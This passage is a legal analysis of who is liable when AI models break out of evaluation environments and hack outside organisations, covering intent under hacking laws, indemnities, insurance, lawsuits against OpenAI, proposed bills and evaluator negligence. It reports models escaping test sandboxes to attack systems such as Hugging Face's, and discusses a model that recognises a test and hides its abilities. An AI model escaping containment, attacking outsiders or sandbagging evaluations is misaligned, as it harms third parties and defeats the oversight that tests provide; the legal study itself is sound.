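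Computer-misuse laws generally require a guilty state of mind. The federal CFAA refers to intentional access, while California's Penal Code section 502 refers to knowing access. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the connection. If that is true, it is hard to show that either company intended to enter a real organisation's systems. AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI, but it doesn't remove the need to prove intent or knowledge.

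Another obstacle is that the CFAA bars private claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim can't win under it just by showing that the developer trained the model negligently. The victim would need to prove that the developer intended the access, or perhaps that it learned about the intrusion and let it continue.

Anthropic used the word "reckless" to describe how a model behaved, but a criminal court would ask what a person or company knew. Lawyers at the Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent did something unlawful, though some offences require only recklessness. Most victims therefore have a better chance with a negligence claim.

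### When the tester is a government

Governments can limit lawsuits against themselves. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for federal employees' negligence but exempts decisions that involve policy judgement. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this exemption doesn't apply when an employee breaks a specific mandatory rule.

Suppose CAISI, the US government's testing centre, deliberately connects a test to the internet to make it realistic, and a model damages a company's server. The government could argue that the connection was a policy choice, which the law protects from lawsuits. The company would have a better claim if an employee had ignored a written rule to disconnect the machine. Before suing, the company must file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and it can't recover punitive damages.

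The Act doesn't make the US government liable for its contractors' negligence unless the government controls their day-to-day work in detail. A government contract doesn't automatically give the contractor immunity either. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court denied immunity to a marketing company that had allegedly violated both federal law and the government's instructions. An evaluator that followed valid instructions from CAISI might share the government's immunity, but one that accidentally left its own network open probably wouldn't.

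A victim of a test by the UK institute could sue in Britain, where the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' torts, much as a private employer would be. An American company would struggle to sue in American courts. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because foreign governments are generally immune from such claims when part of the alleged wrong happened abroad. The same reasoning would probably protect the UK institute if a test in London damaged a server in Ohio.

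### Indemnities and liability caps

The developer and the evaluator can agree in advance how to divide the cost of an accident. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's losses from specified claims. The evaluator might cover claims arising from its test environment, while the developer covers claims arising from undisclosed behaviour in its model. If a model behaves recklessly in a badly isolated test environment, both promises could apply, so the contract should state which takes priority.

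An indemnity can be expensive even for a party that did nothing wrong. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a company that had promised to defend another against claims had to pay for that defence, even though a jury later found that the company hadn't been negligent. The parties can agree to a different rule in their contract. A small evaluator might reasonably accept liability for its own mistakes but refuse to pay a rich developer's lawyers before anyone has established fault.

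Standard terms can put almost all the risk on the customer. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. An evaluator that tested a model under such terms, without a separate agreement, could have trouble recovering any of the cost from the developer. The terms wouldn't stop an outsider from suing the developer directly.

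A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. California courts generally enforce caps between businesses for claims of ordinary negligence. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), an appeals court upheld a clause that protected a testing laboratory from its client's claims. But in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. A cap that covers an evaluator's honest mistakes might therefore be unenforceable if the evaluator deliberately disabled the barriers around a test.

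### How a $2 million loss is divided

In the previous section's example, a model escaped from a contractor's test in March 2027 and cost a logistics company $2 million in repairs. Suppose a California court finds both the evaluator and the developer negligent, and assigns 70% of the fault to the evaluator and 30% to the developer. Their contract caps the evaluator's liability to the developer at $500,000.

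In California, defendants who share responsibility for one injury are jointly and severally liable for its economic losses, so the logistics company can collect the full $2 million from either defendant, although it can't collect twice. Whoever pays can then recover the other's share through a contribution claim (California lawyers often call this version "equitable indemnity").

| Who pays the victim | Recovers from the other party | Developer finally bears | Evaluator finally bears |
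|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays $2 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Evaluator pays $2 million | $600,000 | $600,000 | $1.4 million |

If the developer pays, it would normally recover 70%, or $1.4 million, from the evaluator, but the cap reduces this to $500,000. If the evaluator pays, it recovers the developer's 30% share, or $600,000. The victim's choice of whom to collect from therefore changes the developer's final cost by $900,000, even though the court divides fault the same way in both cases.

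The cap doesn't bind the logistics company, which never signed the contract, so the evaluator could still have to pay it the full $2 million. A small nonprofit that negotiates a $500,000 cap could therefore lose more than that. To cover outsiders' claims, it would need an indemnity from the developer, insurance or both.

The example assumes that:

- the whole loss is recoverable and the victim wasn't at fault
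- the cap covers contribution as well as claims for breach of contract
- the cap limits only the evaluator's debts to the developer
- both companies can pay, and no other indemnity or insurance applies
- legal fees and interest are left out

If the evaluator had only $300,000, the victim could collect that and recover the remaining $1.7 million from the developer. Joint and several liability makes the developer bear the risk that its contractor can't pay, which gives it a reason to care about the evaluator's finances. If the developer was not negligent and none of the exceptions applied, it would owe nothing, and the victim would lose the $1.7 million.

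Other states divide the loss differently. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the fault. The logistics company could there collect $2 million from the evaluator, but no more than $600,000 from the developer.

### Insurance

An evaluator may have several insurance policies and still lack cover for accidental damage to an outsider's systems. General liability insurance pays mainly for bodily injury and damage to physical property, and the standard policy excludes the loss of electronic data. Cyber insurance often focuses on attacks on the policyholder's own network. A technology company's professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in its services, is a better fit, but the policy must cover claims by outsiders as well as clients.

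Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. An evaluator whose policy has such an exclusion might not be covered for its main business. It should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers damage caused by a model that gets out of a test and attacks an outsider's systems.

The way an insurance policy counts incidents can matter as much as the amount of cover. Irregular argued that its customers' disclosures weren't materially separate incidents because one evaluation scenario had caused them all. Critics saw this as a way to make the problem look smaller, but the distinction might also matter to an insurer. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per incident, with a limit of $5 million a year, and one faulty setup causes $1 million in damage to each of four companies. The insurer pays $1 million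 if that counts as one incident, or $4 million, less any deductibles, if it counts as four. California courts tend to look at the cause of the losses, as in *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), where an appeals court held that a long series of fuel thefts could count as one occurrence.

Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. Anthropic discovered the January incident in August. An evaluator that changed insurers between those months could have no cover, because the old policy had expired and the new one might exclude earlier work. Notifying the insurer promptly can preserve cover, but the evaluator has to know that something went wrong.

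Congress could require insurance for the largest risks. A panel in Washington discussed borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act, which makes nuclear power companies buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. A pool could help a victim whose loss exceeds one evaluator's assets. But it would have to set premiums based on very little accident history, and small nonprofits might not be able to afford the insurance if every evaluator had to buy the same coverage.

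### The right to check past tests

An evaluator may discover a fault months after a client's test ends. A commentary in SC Media proposes giving clients a contractual right to find out whether the fault affected their earlier tests. The evaluator would record which version of the environment it used, whether that version allowed internet access, and which model and safeguards it contained. It could then compare every past test with the faulty setup and tell each client the result.

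The commentary's proposal would also widen the duty to notify. Many contracts require a warning only when something goes wrong in the client's own project. The proposal would require one whenever the evaluator finds a serious fault in an environment that the client's tests used, even while working for someone else. Minor bugs would be excluded so that clients wouldn't hear about every one.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and after finding the fourth incident it widened its review to about 481 million transcripts. An evaluator that deleted its logs after 90 days couldn't have checked a January test in August. But keeping logs for longer is risky, because they may contain dangerous material or another client's secrets, and a victim could demand them in a lawsuit. An evaluator could hold less sensitive material by keeping a short record of every setup for years and deleting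 most of the models' output sooner.

A right for clients doesn't directly help outsiders, who may never learn that a model entered their systems. The two organisations that Anthropic reached didn't know until it told them. A better clause would make either the evaluator or the developer responsible for promptly warning affected third parties. Legal duties to report incidents to regulators don't always cover this kind of harm.

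### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The first known lawsuits over the break-ins have come from nonprofits and a state, not from the companies whose systems the models entered. Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Irregular and its clients haven't said whether any organisation affected by Irregular's tests is considering a claim. Companies can settle such claims privately, so some may have asked for money without disclosing it.

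The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in late September. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack violated California's computer-misuse law and argues that AB 316 bars OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST claims that the attack forced it to spend resources on educating regulators and the public, not that OpenAI's agents hacked it. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law if it diverted resources to respond to a threat to its mission. That precedent helps LASST show that it can sue, but it would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. AB 316 may also be a poor fit for its case, since the section concerns harm that AI allegedly caused "to the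 plaintiff".

In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than damages, and doesn't name Irregular or any other evaluator as a defendant. A win could change how developers test their models, but it wouldn't compensate the companies that were hacked.

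California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's rights. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes the case as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. Florida had already brought a broader case, which also mentions agents that escaped their test environments.

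California Attorney General Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that the company misled the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI may be right to criticize Bonta's choice of target, but other companies' accidents wouldn't excuse any negligence of its own.

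California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, changes to OpenAI's practices, and any profits the company made from the alleged misconduct. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately, but an order to change its testing might still cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

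Such an order could also affect outside evaluators. If the court required OpenAI to approve every test environment, OpenAI might pass that duty on to them through its contracts. The suit also names 100 unidentified defendants, but this is a routine step in California that lets a plaintiff add parties later, and it doesn't mean that the state plans to sue evaluators. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported in November.

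### Proposals in Congress

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would address the problem of intent by changing what prosecutors and victims must prove. A company that knowingly runs an agent could be liable if the agent recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer could face civil and criminal liability if it failed to provide reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

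In a contractor's test, the evaluator would probably be the operator and the model's creator the developer, so both could be liable. Evaluators often need to disable safeguards to find out whether a model can hack. The bill could therefore discourage the tests that show developers which models are dangerous, unless Congress wrote an exemption or the courts accepted a sealed environment as a reasonable safeguard. A blanket exemption for testing would be too broad, because it would cover the accidents that led to the bill.

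At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). Earlier that month, senators had discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That power would let the government intervene before an accident, but it wouldn't by itself compensate a victim.

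In the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still described both bills as proposals on 18 November. Like the FRONTIER Act, both will lapse in January unless they pass first.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Hawley's support gives a liability bill some Republican backing, but 56 votes fall short of the 60 most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster. President Trump, who has repeatedly opposed new AI regulation, could also veto the bill.

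## Who is liable when an evaluation misses a danger?

An evaluator can contribute to harm by reporting that a dangerous model is low-risk, even if the test itself causes no accident. Suppose an evaluation organisation in California reports that a new model gives beginners little useful help with hacking. The developer publishes the report and releases the model, and a teenager uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The attack delays a patient's treatment, and she suffers lasting injuries. The developer withdraws the model and loses sales. A software company that built its product on the model loses customers, and an investor who had read the report loses money.

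No court appears to have held an AI evaluator liable for missing a danger. Anyone who sued would have to argue from cases about accountants, inspectors and product certifiers.

### The developer's claim

The developer has a contract with the evaluator, so it doesn't have to prove that the evaluator owed it a duty. But it would have to prove that a competent evaluator would have found the danger, for example because this one gave up after a few attempts or misread its own results. In *Gagne v. Bertran* (1954), where a soil tester had underestimated the depth of loose fill on a building plot, the California Supreme Court held that people who hire experts can expect reasonable care and competence, not infallibility.

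The developer's own conduct could weaken its claim against the evaluator. The developer chose the model version, the deadline and the tools, and it probably ran its own hacking tests. If those tests showed the danger and the developer kept the results from the evaluator, it would have a weak case against the evaluator for missing it. The contract may also cap what the developer can recover. An evaluator who works for free can still be liable for careless work.

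### Readers who lost only money

American courts have long restricted claims for money lost through careless information. The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1.07 million when it was insolvent. One of the importer's employees had added more than $700,000 of invented sales to the books, and the accountants never checked them. They supplied 32 certified copies of the balance sheet, and a finance company lent the importer money after seeing one.

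The court agreed that a jury could find the audit careless but held that the accountants owed a duty of care only to their client. Otherwise, Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, one blunder could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They could still be liable to lenders for fraud, which includes pretending to know something they didn't. An evaluator that claimed to have run tests it had skipped could be liable on that ground.

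Cardozo distinguished an earlier case in which bean weighers were liable to a buyer for an incorrect certificate of weight because the seller had ordered it specifically for that buyer. Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* develops this idea. A professional who carelessly supplies false information is liable to a limited group of people whom she means to guide, or knows her client means to guide. They must have relied on the information in the transaction she had in mind or one much like it. An auditor who knows that the client wants a $50,000 loan can be liable to the lender without knowing its name. But an auditor generally isn't liable to lenders for a routine annual report, even though they often read such reports.

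The California Supreme Court adopted section 552 for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Arthur Young had approved accounts showing that Osborne Computer had made a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert found more than 40 faults in the audit and calculated that Osborne had in fact lost over $3 million. A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million, but the court overturned the award by five votes to two. It held that only the client can sue for a careless audit. Readers whom the auditor specifically intended to influence can sue for careless misstatements in the report, and other foreseeable readers can sue only for intentional fraud.

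An investor who finds an evaluation on a developer's website therefore probably has no negligence claim in California. The software company has a stronger claim if the evaluator knew the developer wanted the report to persuade that company to buy. In New York, the company would also need to show that the evaluator did something that linked it to the company, such as discussing the report with the company directly.

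Share offerings are an exception. Under section 11 of the federal Securities Act, share buyers can sue an expert over a materially wrong report if she agreed to be named as its author in the company's registration statement. She has a defence if she investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe what she wrote. The section covers people whose profession "gives authority" to their statements, and it is uncertain whether AI evaluators qualify. An evaluator could avoid this risk by refusing to let a developer cite her report in a share offering.

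### The injured patient

The rules in *Ultramares* and *Bily* concern financial loss. Courts are more willing to impose liability for physical injury, which the *Restatement* covers in separate sections. Under section 311, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm that results when another person acts on it, including harm to third parties. Section 324A covers services, such as inspections, that protect other people. Under that section, the patient would have to show that the evaluator's carelessness increased the risk to her, that the evaluator had taken over a duty the developer owed her, or that someone's reliance on the evaluation led to her injury.

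Someone injured by an AI system doesn't need to have read the evaluator's report to sue the evaluator over it. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), school officials had allegedly recommended a former colleague without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct, and a student at his next school said he had assaulted her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the officials because the school that hired him had relied on their letters. But the officials allegedly knew about the complaints, so the case is less helpful to someone suing an evaluator that made an honest mistake.

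*Artiglio v. Corning* (1998) favours the evaluator. Dow Chemical had studied the toxicity of silicones for Dow Corning, which made breast implants. The court held that Dow Chemical owed no duty to women with the implants, partly because its research was too remote from the safety of that product. An evaluator that had tested only a model's knowledge of biology could cite this case in its defence if the model later helped a hacker. The case would help less if the evaluator had been hired specifically to test whether the model could hack.

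The patient must also prove that a correct report would have prevented her injury. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the evaluator's mistake did not cause the injury. The evaluator might argue that the teenager's crime caused it, but that defence is weak when the test was meant to find out whether criminals could use the model.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

European courts have dealt with a certifier whose mistake affected people's health. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone that wasn't approved for the human body. The German company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, an organisation that checks a manufacturer before it can put the CE mark on a medical device and sell it in the EU. TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and 2010 and found no breach, according to the French medical newspaper Le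 Quotidien du Médecin. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, switched to the approved silicone and hid the evidence.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, and the German courts referred questions about the EU rules to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. If a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left each country to decide when a patient could claim compensation.

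In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. The highest court, the Cour de cassation, set aside that second decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris. In 2021, the Paris court found TÜV liable for part of the period. TÜV's lawyer said the ruling contradicted *Schmitt*, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable par la cour d'appel* (2021).

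The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) confirmed that TÜV was liable, and its reasoning fits *Schmitt* better than TÜV's lawyer suggested. PIP's records showed that it had bought too little approved gel to make its implants, and none in 2004, a warning sign that justified a surprise visit. Patients could claim compensation for anxiety, even if they lived outside the EU.

The court also held TÜV's French subcontractor liable. Its auditors had played down the problems they found, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grown closer to the company. In France, at least, a freelancer or small firm that does part of an AI evaluation can't assume that only the organisation whose name is on the report will be liable.

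According to the law firm Noerr, German lower courts had rejected claims because they thought TÜV only had to inspect PIP's quality system, not its materials. A health insurer then sought about €50,000 for 26 women's operations. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, held in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) that patients had no rights under the contract between PIP and TÜV, because PIP had signed it to gain access to the market. But the court found that the rules on notified bodies were meant to protect patients, so a claim in tort was possible. It sent the case back to Nuremberg without deciding whether TÜV had been careless. The trade association MedTech Europe overstated the ruling in *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020), describing it as a finding of liability outside contract.

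### Is an AI evaluator more like an auditor or a certifier?

| | Financial auditor | Medical device certifier | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual harm from a mistake | Lost money | Injury | Either |
| Effect of a favourable report | Helps the client raise money | Lets the client sell in the EU | Informs a release that US law generally allows anyway |
| Standards for the work | Detailed professional standards | EU legislation | No settled technical standard |
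| Access | The client's books and records | The client's documents and premises | Mostly whatever the contract allows |

A red team has a weaker argument than a financial auditor that its client is mainly responsible for any mistake. In *Bily*, the California Supreme Court called an auditor "a watchdog, not a bloodhound". The client prepares the accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. METR does similar work when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports. A red team is closer to a bloodhound, because the developer hires it to look for dangers and it produces the results itself.

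A court would struggle to decide what a competent evaluator should have done. Accountants' guide to auditing standards already ran to more than 1,000 pages in 1991, yet one court still thought that few audits could survive criticism with hindsight. The Frontier Model Forum reports that there are no technical standards for frontier models and that assessors design their studies differently. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, doesn't settle how many hacking attempts are enough. Each side in a lawsuit could therefore easily find an expert to support it.

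Limited access can excuse an evaluator, but not for every claim it makes. The Forum says assessors often struggle to get a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original tests, which they may need to check a developer's results. An evaluator that lacked them should say so or decline to reach a conclusion. Auditors decline by issuing a standard statement called a disclaimer of opinion.

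A model that recognises a test and hides its abilities resembles PIP changing its silicone before an inspection, although the model's developer, unlike PIP, may not know about the deception. *Schmitt* suggests a sensible rule: an evaluator needn't assume that every model is deceiving it, but should investigate further if the transcripts show that a model suspects it is being tested.

Published caveats best protect an evaluator against claims from people who read them. An investor can't reasonably rely on a report for something it expressly excludes. The patient didn't agree to the caveats, but they can help show what the evaluator undertook to do. A developer may also quote the conclusion without the caveats, so an evaluator has good reason to publish its own full report when the contract allows.

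### The new state laws

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315 regulate auditors, but their main provisions don't entitle victims of a careless audit to compensation or limit how much they can recover. Ordinary contract and tort law therefore probably determines whether an auditor owes compensation, and how much.

SB 315 bars private lawsuits over violations, so the patient couldn't sue an auditor merely for ignoring the Act's auditing standards, but she could probably still sue for ordinary negligence. Negligence can be easier to prove in California, where courts presume carelessness if someone violates a law and causes the kind of injury the law was designed to prevent (Evidence Code section 669). A victim could try to use that presumption against an auditor that hid a conflict of interest in breach of AB 1405, but would have to show that the conflict led to the missed danger.

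Compulsory audits might also widen liability for financial loss. When someone has a public duty to supply information, Section 552 extends their liability to the people the duty is meant to protect. An investor could argue that an Illinois auditor has such a duty. The auditor could reply that the Act is meant to protect public safety, not investments. The Illinois Public Accounting Act limits claims against licensed accountants by people who aren't their clients, but a specialist AI evaluator without an accounting licence couldn't rely on it.

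### Would liability make evaluators more careful?

In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), the New Jersey Supreme Court argued that making accountants liable to more of the people who read their audits could lead them to supervise their work more closely, and that clients would pay most of the extra cost. For AI evaluators, the risk of a lawsuit could also offset the temptation to please a developer that might hire them again. The argument is stronger for injured people than for investors, because an investor can commission its own audit or demand better terms, as the California court pointed out in *Bily*, but a hospital patient can do neither.

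The California court doubted that liability would improve audits much, and noted that nobody had presented data showing that it would. It quoted the legal economist Daniel Fischel, who argued that liability deters carelessness only if careful firms are less likely to lose in court. Suppose a careless evaluator has a 10% chance of having to pay $5 million. If careful work reduces the chance to 1%, it saves an expected $450,000. If juries can't recognise careful work and the chance falls only to 8%, it saves $100,000, and the evaluator won't spend $300,000 on better tests just to reduce its liability. Without settled standards, the second case is quite plausible.

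Small nonprofits would be the most exposed. Faculty can raise its fee to cover the risk, but METR charges developers nothing and would have to ask donors to pay for its insurance and lawyers. A virologist who writes one opinion for a fixed fee might decide that the job isn't worth risking her savings. The evaluators who remained might protect themselves with so many caveats that readers would learn little. They might also exaggerate dangers, since missing one could cost them far more than a false alarm.

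Victims may not need the evaluator's money if the developer is liable too. In *Bily* the client was bankrupt, and the reinsurer Gen Re attributes the many lawsuits against PIP's certifier largely to PIP's inadequate insurance. A large frontier developer, by contrast, could pay for most injuries. That weakens the case for suing evaluators, but only if a favourable report doesn't excuse the developer. If it does, victims might get nothing from either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies better than it protects people.

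Insurance could keep small evaluators in business while compensating victims. But policies for professional mistakes often exclude bodily injury, and general liability policies often exclude professional services, so an evaluator could hold both and still have no cover for an injured patient's claim. Developers could pay for suitable insurance as a condition of the test, so that nonprofit evaluators wouldn't have to spend donations on it. Insurers might then require evaluators to meet minimum standards for their methods, though they would have few past claims to help them judge which methods work.

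Legislators could also cap an evaluator's liability to outsiders, which a contract with the developer can't do. Germany caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million, but sets no cap for gross negligence. A similar rule for AI evaluators could remove the cap for those who conceal a result or ignore clear warning signs. The cap shouldn't depend on the evaluator's fee. METR charges nothing, so if its cap were a multiple of its fee, victims could recover nothing from it.
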